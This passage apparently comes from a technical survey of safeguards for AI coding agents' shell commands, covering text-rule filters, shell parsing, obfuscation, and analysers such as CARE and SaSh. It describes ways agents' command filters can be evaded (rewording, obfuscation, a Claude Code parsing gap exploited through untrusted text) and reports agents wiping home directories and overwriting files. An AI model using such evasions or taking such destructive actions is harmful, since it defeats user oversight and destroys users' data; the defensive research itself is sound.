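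Other rules in the same set have similar gaps. One blocks queries that contain `DROP TABLE`, `DROP DATABASE` or `TRUNCATE`, all of which can remove whole tables or their contents. Another blocks terminal commands that contain `rm -rf` or one of three similar strings. A third blocks any command that contains both `rm` and a common document extension such as `.csv`. As written, it blocks `cat storm.csv`, which only displays a file, because "storm" contains "rm". None of these rules blocks `mv a x`, which can overwrite an existing file named `x`.

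Many of the system's other rules concern the order of calls, and proving compliance with those is more useful. For instance, an agent must look up a table's structure before it changes a row, and must list a folder before it deletes a file. These rules make the agent collect information, but they don't ensure that it draws the right conclusion. A rule capping the number of deleted rows would limit the loss directly, but checking it requires information about the table.

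### Limits that the makers state

Several makers of coding agents warn users not to rely on these rules for security. Anthropic writes that a rule to block or question a command "isn't a security boundary around the program", because it matches the way Claude usually writes the command, not every way to start the same program. Anthropic also calls patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule that permits the download program `curl` to fetch pages from GitHub. A rule with an `http` address doesn't match the same address beginning with `https`, so the user is asked about a command that the rule was supposed to permit.

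Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, which covers agents in the editor Visual Studio Code, describes the automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Microsoft's reasons are that the parser may miss some commands in a line and that the editor parses commands for the shells zsh and fish with the grammar of another shell, bash. Microsoft adds that the editor's detection of commands that write to files is limited and that obfuscation can defeat the matching.

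In an earlier edition of the Gemini CLI manual, Google described the tool's rules for excluding commands as "simple string matching" and "not a security mechanism", and advised users to list the commands they wanted to permit instead. The newer edition marks the exclusion list as obsolete and directs users to a "policy engine". That engine can also match commands by a prefix or a regular expression, so its rules can still depend on how a command is worded.

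Anthropic and Microsoft both recommend adding a sandbox, whose restrictions apply however the agent words a command.

### The case for text rules

These warnings concern security, and a filter that a determined attacker can evade may still prevent many accidents. Text rules need no model of the database or copy of the disk, and they are quick to apply. The monitor of He and colleagues compares calls with the rules directly, without a proof tool, and this takes negligible time compared with running the language model. In their airline tests with one model, the median step took about one second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it, because blocking bad calls early saved the agent from recovering from them.

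People can also inspect and test the rules. Codex lets a rule's author attach examples of commands the rule should and should not match, and checks them when it loads the rule. Zed has a similar tester, and its manual warns that a typo in a blocking rule can stop legitimate work. When a filter wrongly blocks or allows a command, its owner can find and correct the rule responsible.

Text rules are most useful when a command's wording almost determines its effect. Zed has a few built-in rules, which users cannot switch off, that block the recursive deletion of the root of the file system, the home folder, the current folder and its parent, whatever the order of the command's options. Hardly anyone wants to delete the root of the file system, and doing so is disastrous on almost any computer, so a rule against it works with little information about the disk and will rarely raise a false alarm.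 A rule against `mv`, which people use all the time, would raise many more false alarms.

Accidents also tend to take familiar forms. ShellCheck, which is free and works without information about where the game is installed, will warn a developer who repeats the Steam mistake today in its original wording. Rules help less with an agent that rewords a blocked command and tries again, because they mainly cover the usual wordings.

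## Working out what the shell will run

The shell expands a command before running it, so the program receives only the expanded text. To predict the command's effect, an analysis first has to work out what that text will be.

### One command, step by step

The POSIX standard (The Open Group, 2024) sets the order of the steps that the shell takes to process a command. One harmless example is `echo $who "$(date +%Y) notes" *.txt`, run in 2026 in a folder that contains `a.txt` and `notes.txt`, with the variable `who` set to `Ana Ben`.

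| Step | Result | Known from the text | Known only when the shell runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Four words: `echo`, `$who`, `"$(date +%Y) notes"` and `*.txt` | Where each word ends, and that `date` will run too | Whether `echo` is an alias, a user's abbreviation for other text |
| Variable and command substitution | `$who` becomes `Ana Ben`, and `$(date +%Y)` becomes `2026` | Which variable and which embedded command supply the text | The value of `who` and the output of `date` |
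| Field splitting | `Ana Ben` becomes two words | That only the unquoted text can split | How many words result |
| Wildcard expansion | `*.txt` becomes `a.txt` and `notes.txt` | The pattern | The names in the folder |
| Quote removal | `"2026 notes"` loses its quotes but stays one word | Which quotes disappear | Nothing more |
| Execution | `echo` prints its five arguments | The name `echo` | Whether the name leads to a function, a built-in command or a program file |

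Command substitution can have effects of its own. To run `echo "$(date)"`, the shell first runs `date` and uses its output as the argument. If the embedded command deleted a file instead, the file would be gone before `echo` started. An analysis therefore has to examine every embedded command, even inside a command that only prints.

The number of arguments also depends on the state. If `who` is empty, the unquoted `$who` produces no argument, and `echo` receives three arguments instead of five. The quoted form, `"$who"`, always produces exactly one argument. If no file matches `*.txt`, the shell passes the pattern itself as an argument.

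Because the shell parses commands before expanding variables, an analysis can usually find where each command begins and ends without knowing the variables' values. If `who` held `Ana; pwd`, `echo $who` would print the semicolon and the shell would not run `pwd`. Quotes inside a variable's value also stay in the text, according to GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions*, a manual page for the Bash shell. The main exception is `eval`, which makes the shell parse and expand the already expanded text again.

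The Steam updater's line `rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*` quoted the variable correctly, but quotes don't protect against an empty value. If the developers had written `"${STEAMROOT:?}"/*`, the shell would have stopped with an error when the variable was empty or unset, and an analysis could have ruled out this failure from the text alone. Without the colon, `${STEAMROOT?}` stops the shell only when the variable is unset, not when it is empty.

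The shell also redirects output before it starts the program. When it runs `sort notes.txt > notes.txt`, it empties `notes.txt` before `sort` can read it, even though the command looks like it sorts the file in place.

A just-in-time analysis gets the missing values by examining each command just before it runs, but by then the earlier commands have already made their changes. Lazarek and colleagues argue for analysing scripts ahead of time, and their analyser SaSh represents unknown values with symbols. A tutorial at POPL 2026, a programming languages conference, taught a hybrid of static and run-time analysis for finding catastrophic `rm` bugs.

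### Why shell is hard to parse

Most compilers first split a program's text into words and then fit the words into a grammar. Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2017) explain in *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* why this doesn't work for the shell. The word `for` begins a loop when it starts a command, but in `echo for` it is just a word to print. A line break has four possible meanings, depending on where it occurs. Embedded commands can be nested to any depth, so a simple text pattern can't find where one ends.

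Aliases make parsing shell scripts undecidable. In an example by Jeannerod and colleagues, a script runs a program called `./foo`, then makes `x` an alias for `ls` if the program succeeded and for the empty string if it failed. A later line begins with `x for i in a b`. Here `for` begins a loop if `x` is empty, but is the name of a file to list if `x` is `ls`. To parse the line, a parser would have to know whether `./foo` succeeds, and no program can determine that for every possible `./foo`.

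*Morbig* (Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen, 2018) nevertheless presents a parser, also called Morbig, that works on almost all the scripts the researchers collected. The parser first treats a word that might be a keyword as one, and if that causes a syntax error, it goes back and treats the word as ordinary text. It avoids the undecidable case by accepting alias definitions only outside conditions and loops, as Debian's *MORBIG(1)* explains.

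Jeannerod and colleagues tried the parser on the scripts that Debian, a version of Linux, runs when it installs, upgrades or removes software packages. The parser succeeded on 31,484 of 31,521 scripts, or 99.88%. Only two scripts defined an alias, neither inside a condition or loop, and 30 used `eval`. Oils (2019), a project developing a new shell, similarly concluded that Bash's grammar is undecidable but that almost all of it can be parsed statically.

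Much of what the Debian scripts do is also visible in their text. More than half of the 3,564 `for` loops run through a fixed list, so an analysis can write out every iteration. Of 6,227 `case` statements, which choose between several actions, 5,062 depend on the script's first argument. Debian's rules list the possible values of that argument, so an analysis can try them all.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because package maintainers write for a known setting and have no reason to confuse a parser. Jeannerod and colleagues point out that a parser can misinterpret a script without reporting an error.

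Parsing gives only the structure of a script. To determine what the script does, an analysis needs a formal semantics, a set of exact rules for how each construct changes the shell's state. Greenberg and Blatt (2020) provide one in *Executable Formal Semantics for the POSIX Shell*. Their system, Smoosh, has rules for each stage of expansion and rules for running commands. The two sets refer to each other because the shell runs embedded commands during expansion.

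Smoosh also runs as a shell, so its developers could test the rules. Smoosh passed all 418 POSIX conformance tests. Bash failed four, and four other shells failed between 20 and 35 each.

In a second mode, Smoosh simulates the operating system and follows a script without touching real files. The simulation explores only one path through the script, doesn't track what files contain, and can't run other programs. It can show which arguments `rm` would receive, but predicting what `rm` would do with them requires a specification of `rm`.

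### When the checker and the shell disagree

If the checker parses a text differently from the shell, its conclusions apply to a command that will never run. The two can differ even when both follow the POSIX standard, because the standard leaves many details open. Greenberg and Blatt give this example:

`f() { break; echo hi; }; while true; do f; break; done`

In one example, a loop calls the function `f`, which contains the command `break`, and then runs `echo hi`. Most shells ignore the `break` because the loop is outside the function, so they print `hi`. The shell zsh and an old version of Bash that came with macOS exit the loop and print nothing. If `echo hi` were a deletion, a checker that used the wrong shell's rule would be wrong about whether the deletion runs.

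Two shells on the same computer can interpret the same command differently. Bash turns `echo file{1,2}.txt` into two file names, while dash, the default for scripts on Debian and Ubuntu, prints the braces unchanged. Microsoft's PowerShell also differs between versions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *PowerPeeler* that `'t/e#st'.Split('/#')` produces three pieces of text in version 5 and one in version 7.

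POSIX requires a shell to run each complete command in a script before it parses the next. If a script's first line is `echo start` and its second is a stray `done`, the shell prints `start` before it reports the syntax error. A checker that parses the whole file first might reject the script as invalid and miss the effects of the commands above the error.

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a vulnerability in Claude Code versions before 1.0.93, in which parsing gaps let an attacker bypass the check that identified read-only commands. To exploit this reliably, the attacker had to get untrusted text into the material the agent was reading.

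A checker can reduce the danger by refusing any command it can't parse. CARE, Liu and colleagues' system for checking agents' shell commands before they run, does this if the text also contains a high-risk word. In one of their tests, its parser failed on 11% of 65 dangerous Bash commands. Refusing these commands doesn't help when a parser misreads a command without reporting an error.

Using the shell's own parser removes many differences in how the checker and the shell interpret a command, but the checker inherits that parser's bugs. An agent can also start a program directly with the list of arguments the checker approved, so that no shell parses the text again. The agent then can't use pipes, wildcards or the shell's other conveniences.

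### How wording can hide a command

Obfuscation uses the shell's ordinary rules to make a command hard to recognise. Four kinds of rule account for most of it:

- **Quoting.** The shell removes quotes before execution, so `"echo" hello` does the same as `echo hello`. A parser can undo this exactly because the text contains all the necessary information.
- **Substitution.** Part of the command comes from a variable or an embedded command. An analysis can resolve `w=hello; echo "$w"` because the assignment is in the text, but it can't resolve `echo "$USER"` without knowing who is logged in.
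- **Encoding.** The text is in another notation, such as Base64, which represents data by ordinary letters and digits, and a program decodes it during the run. An analysis has to recognise both the notation and the point at which decoding happens.
- **Nested interpreters.** The command `sh -c 'echo hello'` gives the quoted text to a second shell, which goes through all the steps again. If the second interpreter is Python, the analysis needs Python's grammar too.

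Legitimate scripts use all four, so their presence is little help in predicting what a command will do. An analysis works better if it undoes them and examines the result.

CARE does this by normalization, rewriting different forms of a command into one standard form. It removes wrappers such as `sh -c`, simplifies quotes and escapes, decodes common notations and resolves some variables. It applies these rewrites once, in a fixed order, without starting any other program. It also keeps the original words so that later checks can examine both versions.

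Liu and colleagues call this *bounded* normalization because it isn't meant to recover the full meaning. Any attempt to do so would need a limit. Decoded text can contain more encoded text, and each layer can be larger than the last. A script can also contain its own decoding program, and predicting the output of an arbitrary program runs into the halting problem. Some values, such as the time or a server's reply, are not in the text. When a normalizer reaches its limit, the safe course is to mark the command as unresolved, because it may be dangerous even if nothing dangerous has been found.

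### CARE's test on obfuscated commands

Liu and colleagues took 50 dangerous commands and disguised each in five ways to make 250 test commands, then added an equal number of harmless commands. Some of the dangerous commands do harm other than destroying data, such as stealing passwords.

They measured the results by the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged commands that really are dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous commands that the system flags. The score is their harmonic mean:

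F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system that flags ten of 100 dangerous commands and nothing else has perfect precision but only 10% recall. Its F1 score is about 18%, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high.

CARE had an F1 score of 88.62% and raised false alarms on 11.6% of the harmless commands. It caught 98% of the commands hidden in wrappers, 92% of those with nested substitutions, 90% of those with unusual separators, and 90% of those with words split across variables. It did worst on commands with escapes and encodings, catching 84% of them.

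A filter of 22 text patterns caught only 39.2% of the disguised commands, so normalization and CARE's other checks together make a large difference. A language model that judged every command caught 98.4% but falsely flagged 25.2% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for recognising unsafe text, scored higher than CARE, with an F1 of 91.70% and a false alarm rate of 4.4%.

The test's results may not carry over to practice. CARE's normalizer targets much the same techniques that the test used, so its score is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar ones. The harmless commands came from a general collection and had not been disguised in the same ways, so a system could score well by flagging anything that looks disguised, even though legitimate scripts also contain wrappers and encoded text.

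The equal mix of dangerous and harmless commands also raises the F1 score. A system that flags 90% of dangerous commands and 10% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 90% when there are equal numbers of each. If only one command in 100 is dangerous, the same system scores about 15%, because false alarms greatly outnumber correct ones.

### Running a script to reveal it

Research on PowerShell shows that an analysis can recover much more if it runs the script. Attackers often disguise PowerShell scripts. PowerShell's `Invoke-Expression` command works much like the shell's `eval`. Li and colleagues sort earlier deobfuscation tools into two groups. Some look for known patterns and undo them with fixed rules, while others use the syntax tree to find disguised fragments and simulate them.

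Many of these tools execute some code, although Li and colleagues call both groups static. PowerDecode intercepts `Invoke-Expression` and records the text it was about to run, which requires running the code that produces the text. The method in *Generic, efficient, and effective deobfuscation and semantic-aware attack detection for PowerShell scripts* executes fragments in an emulator. Only tools that rewrite text by rules, without executing any fragment, are strictly static.

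Li and colleagues' tool, PowerPeeler, runs the whole script in a modified version of PowerShell. It records the value of each expression and replaces the expression with that value in the script's text. This lets it handle loops that decode text one character at a time, which the earlier tools failed to do.

The PowerPeeler paper tests its tool on 4,264 disguised script files and 381 disguised command lines, selected from about 1.7 million malicious samples. PowerPeeler's results were correct in 95% of cases, against 46% for the next best tool. The comparison covers only scripts that run without errors and don't depend on outside files.

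PowerPeeler's results don't show that a static check could do as well. Running an unknown script is safe only in a sandbox, and the sandbox's files, date and network may differ from those of the real computer. For example, a script that deletes old reports only on the first of the month will delete nothing if the sandbox's date is the second.

Running scripts also leaves some disguises in place. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) describes a pipeline that used PowerDecode in a sandbox to clean a collection of scripts. A separate detector found disguised patterns that PowerDecode had not resolved, so the pipeline needed a further stage, with one of the researchers checking the recovered code.

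Language models can rewrite a disguised script without running it, but the readable version may behave differently from the original. *JsDeObsBench* (2025), which tests models on JavaScript, includes a program that prints the third, first and second words of its input, in that order. One model's rewrite printed the second, first and third instead. This example doesn't show how often models make such mistakes, but because they can happen, a checker shouldn't base a guarantee on the rewritten text alone.

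### Text that is not in the command

Even a perfect reading of a command may reveal little about its effects if the command runs other code. For instance, the build tool `make` runs commands from a file called `Makefile`. Each project defines what `make clean` deletes, so an analyzer can't determine this from the command alone. The effects of `npm test` and `python3 job.py` likewise depend on other files.

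Installing software can run scripts that the user never sees. The Debian scripts that Jeannerod and colleagues studied use `rm` 10,383 times, but the command that installs a package contains only the package's name. In the same collection, 2,900 scripts load other scripts, with a total of 4,922 instructions to do so.

If a command runs code from other files that are already on the disk, static analysis can examine that code too. It has to identify which file each tool reads, parse that file according to the language it's written in, and repeat the process for every further file. The analysis is only valid if the files stay unchanged until the command runs. It fails when a build generates a script and then executes it, because the script doesn't exist when the analysis starts.

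Downloaded code is harder to analyze because its text is on another computer. Some installation instructions involve fetching a script and piping it directly into a shell. CARE's structural check gives its highest risk score to any command that pipes text into an interpreter, regardless of the text. The harmless command `echo 'echo hello' | sh` therefore gets the same structural score as a command that pipes a script from an unknown server into a shell. CARE also evaluates each command separately, and Liu and colleagues exclude cases where an agent downloads a file with one command and runs it with a later one from its scope.

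It is safer to save the download to a file, analyse the file and then run that same copy, because the server could send different text if the script were downloaded again after the check. If the download is a compiled program, there is no script to parse, so the analysis has to rely on a specification of the program or treat it as able to do anything its permissions allow.

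## Predicting what a shell program does to files

Expansion determines which programs a script starts and with which arguments. To predict the damage, an analysis also needs a description of what each program does to files. It has to carry each command's result over to the next, since an early failure can make a later command destructive. SaSh, the analyser that Lazarek and colleagues compared with ShellCheck, does this by symbolic execution. It simulates a script with symbols in place of unknown values and records the conditions that lead down each path. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then checks whether a path is possible and what it would destroy.

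### The Steam bug, step by step

The Steam updater's deletion, `rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*`, works as intended whenever `STEAMROOT` holds the folder where Steam is installed. The fault lies more than 300 lines earlier, in the line that sets the variable:

`STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"`

Here `$0` is the name used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` is that name without its last slash and everything after it. For `/opt/steam/update.sh`, that leaves `/opt/steam`. `cd` enters this folder, `echo $PWD` prints its full path, and the shell stores the output in `STEAMROOT`. But the shell can also start the script as `update.sh`. That name has no slash to remove, so the shell runs `cd update.sh`, which fails because `update.sh` is a file. The `&&` then skips `echo`, and `STEAMROOT` stays empty.

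SaSh finds the bug in five steps:

1. It represents the value of `STEAMROOT` by a symbol, *x*, and treats `${0%/*}` as text that could be anything.
2. At `&&`, it splits the analysis into a case in which `cd` succeeds and a case in which `cd` fails.
3. If `cd` succeeds, *x* is the path of the folder it entered. If `cd` fails, *x* is empty.
4. At `rm`, it looks up the command's specification, which states that `rm -r` deletes every path it receives.
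5. It tests the claim that none of these paths is critical, as `/` and `/home` are. If `cd` failed, the path is `/*` and the claim can't be true, so SaSh reports a deletion of `/*` due to an empty `STEAMROOT`.

If `cd` succeeded, `rm` deletes the contents of an unknown folder. That folder could be critical, for instance if somebody had put the updater in `/home`, but it might not be, so SaSh gives no warning for this case. It warns only when a claim is certain to fail on some execution path. Lazarek and colleagues chose this rule because almost every script does something dangerous in some environment, and warning about every possible failure would flag the vast majority of `rm` commands that people write.

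The simplest repair is to put the deletion inside `if [ "$STEAMROOT" != "" ]`. The script can then reach `rm` only when *x* is not empty, so the solver rules out the empty case and the warning disappears.

### How SaSh describes commands

SaSh can't analyze the code of `rm`, which is a separate compiled program, so it relies on a specification that Lazarek and colleagues wrote by hand. Each specification gives a condition that should hold before the command runs, the change if the command succeeds, and the change if it fails.

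| Command | Condition beforehand | Change on success | Change on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat p` | `p` is a file | The file counts as read, and its contents go to the output | None |
| `rm p` | `p` is a file that the script has read | `p` no longer exists | None |
| `rm -r p` | `p` is a directory, or a file that the script has read | `p` no longer exists | None |

SaSh uses whether a script has read a file as a rough proxy for whether anyone needs it. If a script creates or moves a file and then destroys it before any command has read it, the script's author has probably made a mistake. In `mv a x.txt; mv b x.txt`, the second move overwrites a file that nothing has read, so SaSh warns of data loss. It doesn't give this warning for `mv a x` alone, because `x` may not exist.

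This rule caught a real bug in a script for a computing cluster. The script passed a list of files to `mv` through `xargs`, a program that runs another command on each item it receives. SaSh simulates `xargs` as three runs of that command on unknown files. On the second run, the destination may be a file that the first run put there, so SaSh warned that data would be lost unless the destination was already a directory.

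The substitute can also mislead, because a script that runs `cat thesis.txt; rm thesis.txt` meets the condition for `rm` even though displaying a file is not a reason to delete it. The specifications also simplify the commands. SaSh uses the same specification for `rm -f` as for `rm`, even though `rm -f` reports success when the file is missing. It also treats each command as succeeding or failing as a whole. `rm a b c` can delete any combination of the three files, so there are eight possible outcomes, but SaSh considers only the two in which all or none of them are deleted.

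### A simplified disk and simplified text

SaSh models the disk as a flat list of paths. It marks each path as a file, a directory, deleted or unknown, and records whether the script has read it. The list covers only paths that matter to the script, and it omits file contents, permissions and which folders contain which paths. Removing the folder `photos` therefore changes the entry for `photos` but not a separate entry for `photos/a.jpg`. Lazarek and colleagues accepted these gaps because SaSh can reason about a flat list quickly and still find real bugs.

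SaSh simplifies text that it can't determine in a similar way. It can't store every string that a variable might hold, so it keeps three facts about an unknown string: the known text at its start (the prefix), the known text at its end (the suffix), and the range of words into which the shell might split it.

In the command `rm $1/usr`, `$1` is the script's first argument. SaSh represents `$1/usr` as unknown text that ends in `/usr` and can become one or more words. If the argument is `old`, the command deletes `old/usr`. With a space after `old`, the shell splits the text into `old` and `/usr`, and the command targets a system folder. SaSh can detect this danger from the ending and the word count, without needing the argument's exact value. The warning no longer applies if the script quotes the path as `"$1/usr"`.

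SaSh loses everything between a string's prefix and suffix. If a script removes an ending from an unknown string with `${file%.txt}`, SaSh treats the result as a new string that could be anything, even though the script has narrowed down the possibilities.

Lists of file names that pass from one program to another need a more detailed description. *RT*, by Li, Lazarek and colleagues, describes a checker that gives each stage of a pipeline one text pattern for the lines it accepts and another for the lines it produces. In one example, a script finds files and passes their names to `xargs cat`. A file called `my book1.txt` makes the pipeline fail, because `xargs` splits the name at the space and `cat` looks for two files. With `rm` in place of `cat`, the same mistake could delete an unrelated file called `book1.txt`. The checker correctly classified 864 of 954 programs (91%) as faulty or sound,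 taking about 0.02 seconds for each. It complements SaSh because it checks the text passed between programs and doesn't model the files themselves.

### Searching the dangerous branches first

The full Steam updater has 450 lines, with 83 explicit branching points between the faulty assignment and the deletion. If each offered two independent choices, there would be 2⁸³ paths, or about 10²⁵. Assuming that ordinary commands succeed spares SaSh many more branches, but far too many remain to explore.

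SaSh therefore begins with a quick search that, at each condition, follows only the branch with more commands that can have a destructive effect. In `if [ -e $X ]; then rm $Y; else echo skip; fi`, it follows the branch with `rm`. This search may use up to a third of the time limit. SaSh then explores the script more fully and reserves the remaining time for the solver. When two branches leave its simplified disk in the same state, SaSh merges them to avoid analysing the rest of the script twice.

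The effect was largest on debootstrap, a script that installs a basic Debian system. One version deleted the current directory if the user left out the second argument, and the person who reported the bug had run it from their home directory. The deletion came near the end of the script, 276 lines after the faulty assignment, and a loop with 20 branches for reading the user's options came between them. SaSh spent an hour in this part of the script without finding the bug when it didn't use the quick search, but found it within 30 seconds when it did.

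The search counts only command names that appear literally in the text. A branch that deletes files using a command whose name is stored in a variable gets a lower score and is not examined until the fuller exploration.

### What SaSh found

Lazarek and colleagues ran SaSh on the 61 faulty scripts, which contained 116 bugs. SaSh found 115 of them, while ShellCheck had found 42. They held SaSh to a stricter standard, counting a bug only if the warning described the precise problem. On the corrected scripts, SaSh repeated none of its warnings about the repaired bugs.

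Six of the scripts came from reports about Claude Code, including two in which the agent wiped a user's home directory. They are one to four lines long, and SaSh fully analysed each in at most 0.12 seconds. Scripts this short avoid the path explosion that makes the Steam updater hard to analyse.

The one bug that SaSh missed was in another version of debootstrap. With the option `--print-debs`, the script prints the packages it would install and then deletes the target folder that the user named. A user who asks for a list doesn't expect the deletion, but when a script deletes a folder that its user named, the deletion is usually intended. Nothing in the code shows whether the user wanted the deletion, so a more exact simulation of the script would not help. SaSh could catch this bug by treating every folder that a user names as critical, but it would also flag many ordinary cleanup scripts.

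Lazarek and colleagues looked for unknown bugs by running SaSh on open-source projects, and reported 70 bugs in 44 of them, including PyTorch, Kubernetes and vLLM. They confirmed each bug by hand and sent fixes to the maintainers, who had accepted 27 by the time the paper was written. According to their descriptions, 22 of the 70 could make a script remove the wrong files, usually because a path wasn't quoted. Twelve of those 22 were in the compiler for the networking language P4. Most of the other bugs stop a script from working or hide an error without destroying anything.

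The 70 bugs show that SaSh is useful beyond its test collection, but the count leaves out any warnings that the researchers dismissed. The clean result on the corrected scripts is similarly limited, because it concerns warnings about bugs that were already fixed. Neither result gives the false alarm rate a developer would see on new scripts.

### Finding a bug and finishing the analysis

SaSh reported the Steam bug after 4.8 seconds but had not finished analysing the script after 60 seconds. The shorter time matters to somebody who wants to find bugs, but ruling out every bug that SaSh can detect requires a finished analysis.

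On the 61 faulty scripts, SaSh found 97 bugs within one second and 115 within 60 seconds. It timed out on 11 scripts but still found the known bugs in 10 of them. The quick search for deletions made no difference in the first second, when SaSh found 98 bugs without it, but with more time it raised the total from 111 to 115. A version with neither this search nor the assumption that commands succeed found at most 97.

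A separate test timed SaSh's complete analysis of 119 working scripts. SaSh finished 77 within a second, 110 within a minute and 116 within 15 minutes. The last three were unfinished after an hour because their many loops, conditions and file changes overloaded the solver. A check that runs before every command could therefore wait for a complete result on most short scripts, but it would need a rule for scripts whose analysis runs out of time.

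### Why silence is not proof of safety

Even a finished analysis without warnings doesn't prove that a script is safe, because SaSh leaves out many possible outcomes on purpose.

SaSh's most important omission is command failure, which it considers only where the script reacts to a command's success, as with `&&` or `if`. It warns about `mv a new; mv b new`, but by this rule it has nothing to report when the script runs `mkdir new` first, because it assumes that `mkdir` succeeds, which would make `new` a folder and both moves safe. In the Gemini CLI incident, the command to create the folder failed, and the same kind of moves overwrote one file after another.

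SaSh can also miss the effects of commands it has no specification for. It gives them an empty specification, which amounts to assuming that they change nothing. Its library of specifications is small, so a script that calls `./job` can delete anything without a warning. The pipeline checker of Li and colleagues more cautiously assumes that an unknown command can accept and produce any text.

SaSh also leaves parts of the shell language unexamined. It interprets `eval` only when it can determine the whole argument, so it can handle `eval "echo hello"` but not `eval "$1"`. It ignores `trap`, which tells the shell to run a command when a certain event occurs. Many scripts use `trap` to delete temporary files when they exit, so SaSh misses mistakes in those cleanup commands. It follows most loops for only three iterations, and it simulates concurrent commands as though they ran one after another.

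Finally, SaSh looks for eight classes of misbehaviour, such as deleting a critical path, losing unread data or using an undefined variable. Lazarek and colleagues derived these classes by reviewing the scripts on which they later tested SaSh. The score of 115 out of 116 therefore shows that SaSh can detect the kinds of bugs it was built for, but it is little evidence of how well SaSh detects other destructive mistakes. The 70 new bugs are no better evidence of this, since SaSh could only report bugs that fit its classes.

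### Accounting for every possible effect

A sound analysis includes every effect that it can't rule out. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* describes a design that does this by abstract interpretation, which runs the script on summaries of values, such as a text pattern for a path. A rule for each construct in the language turns the summaries of its inputs into a set of effects. Where a script branches, the analysis combines the effects of both branches. For a loop, it applies the rules repeatedly until the summaries stop changing, and makes the summaries coarser if that would take too long.

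The two approaches differ most clearly on a deletion under an unknown directory. Suppose a script may delete files only under `/tmp/work`, and it contains `rm -r "$1/cache"`. The sound analysis represents the path as any text followed by `/cache`, which includes `/home/ana/cache`, so it flags the command. SaSh finds no critical path that the command is certain to delete, so it reports nothing. The sound analysis therefore raises a false alarm if the caller passes `/tmp/work`, while SaSh misses a destructive command if the caller passes `/home/ana`.

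The next table applies both sets of rules to more examples, again with permission to delete only under `/tmp/work`.

| Part of a script | SaSh | Sound analysis |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -r /tmp/work/cache` | Silent | Passes |
| `rm -r "$1/cache"` | Silent | Flags |
| The Steam deletion | Warns | Flags |
| The Steam deletion, if `STEAMROOT` isn't empty | Silent | Flags |
| `./job`, an unknown program | Silent | Flags |

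The sound analysis flags the repaired Steam script because a path can be non-empty and still point to the wrong folder. A developer can avoid the warning by using a fixed path, as in the first row, but a fixed prefix is not enough. In `rm -r "/tmp/work/$1"`, the argument could be `../../home/ana`. Each `..` goes up one folder, so the command would delete `/home/ana`.

A proof that covers every outcome is hard to obtain for ordinary software. *Local Reasoning About the Presence of Bugs* describes an earlier analysis that tried to prove every procedure in a program free of memory errors, but succeeded for only 40–70% of the procedures in large programs. The paper therefore develops an analysis with the narrower aim of reporting only true bugs. SaSh makes a similar choice, but does not formally guarantee that every warning is right.

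The design for agent skills has a proof of soundness, but the proof assumes an analysis with a rule for every construct that can have an effect. The published implementation for shell, Python and JavaScript scans the text for patterns. It meets the proof's condition only if its patterns catch every way of writing an effect, and ShellCheck's results on reworded scripts give little reason to expect that.

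### Specifications from observed runs

Both approaches depend on correct specifications, and people have written most of them by hand. *Caruca* describes a system that produces them automatically:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads a command's manual and lists its options and the type of each argument, such as a number or a path.
2. The system generates many ways to call the command and pairs them with different starting states, in which a path may be missing, a file, an empty folder or a folder with something in it.
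3. It runs every combination in a sandbox and records which files the command reads, creates, changes and deletes.
4. It turns these records into conditions before and after the command.

The language model supplies only the list of options. The description of a command's effects comes from observing it run, so a misleading sentence in the manual can't add a false effect. For `rm`, the system generates 8,749,056 combinations.

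The researchers compared the results with specifications that other people had written for 60 commands. The results were correct for all but `git`, which needs a populated project folder that the system can't generate. Most of the comparisons were about whether a command can safely run in parallel, so the evidence about file effects comes mainly from 18 specifications for Shseer, an analyser that looks for file-related bugs in scripts. All 18 were correct, and with them Shseer found the bugs in all 12 of its test scripts.

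The researchers collected 666,468 commands from scripts on GitHub to see whether the combinations resemble real use. Caruca had tried exactly the same command in 10% of cases, or 97.78% if commands that differ only in file names, numbers, strings or number of arguments count as equivalent. Ignoring these differences is reasonable for `rm`, which treats `a.txt` and `b.txt` alike, but not for `xargs`, whose argument can be the name of any other command. The researchers call the comparison invalid for such cases.

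Producing the specifications takes time, but it only has to be done once for each version of a command. With up to four options at a time, the system needed less than an hour for 80 of 120 commands and more than a day for 24, though some of these times are projections. A limit of two options still covers more than 99% of the commands in the GitHub scripts. With that limit, the system finished 103 commands within an hour, and only one, an image converter, would need more than a day.

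A specification from test runs describes only the behaviour that occurred in them. The system doesn't vary environment variables, so it would miss a cache deletion that a program performs only when a certain variable is set. It also doesn't include symbolic links in its starting states. For common commands, these specifications could still replace SaSh's assumption that an unknown program does nothing.

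### Earlier analysers

*ABASH* (Mazurak and Zdancewic, 2007) presents an analyser for Bash scripts that counts words instead of tracking whole strings. It records whether a piece of text can become no word, one word, or two or more, and warns when text that looks like a single path, such as `$FOO/$BAR`, might split into several words. It can also track whether a user controls the text.

The analyser found bugs in 20 of 49 scripts from public collections. One script, from a tool for managing disk images, ran `rm -rf $IMAGE/var/tmp` without quotes, and `IMAGE` contained an argument supplied by the user. An argument with spaces could add other folders to the deletion. Ordinary users could have deleted any file on the computer if an administrator had let them run the script with full privileges. The analyser found no bugs in 60 startup scripts from Ubuntu, which are better tested. It raised false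 alarms on 11 scripts in each group.

Mazurak and Zdancewic's tool, ABash, does not model the disk, and some of its false alarms could have been avoided only with information about the files. It warns about every use of `eval`, which is more cautious than SaSh's approach. Mazurak and Zdancewic did not guarantee that ABash would find every bug, because they expected that such a guarantee for so flexible a language would overwhelm users with false alarms. They also wrote a small program that guesses a command's options from its manual, a task for which Caruca now uses a language model.

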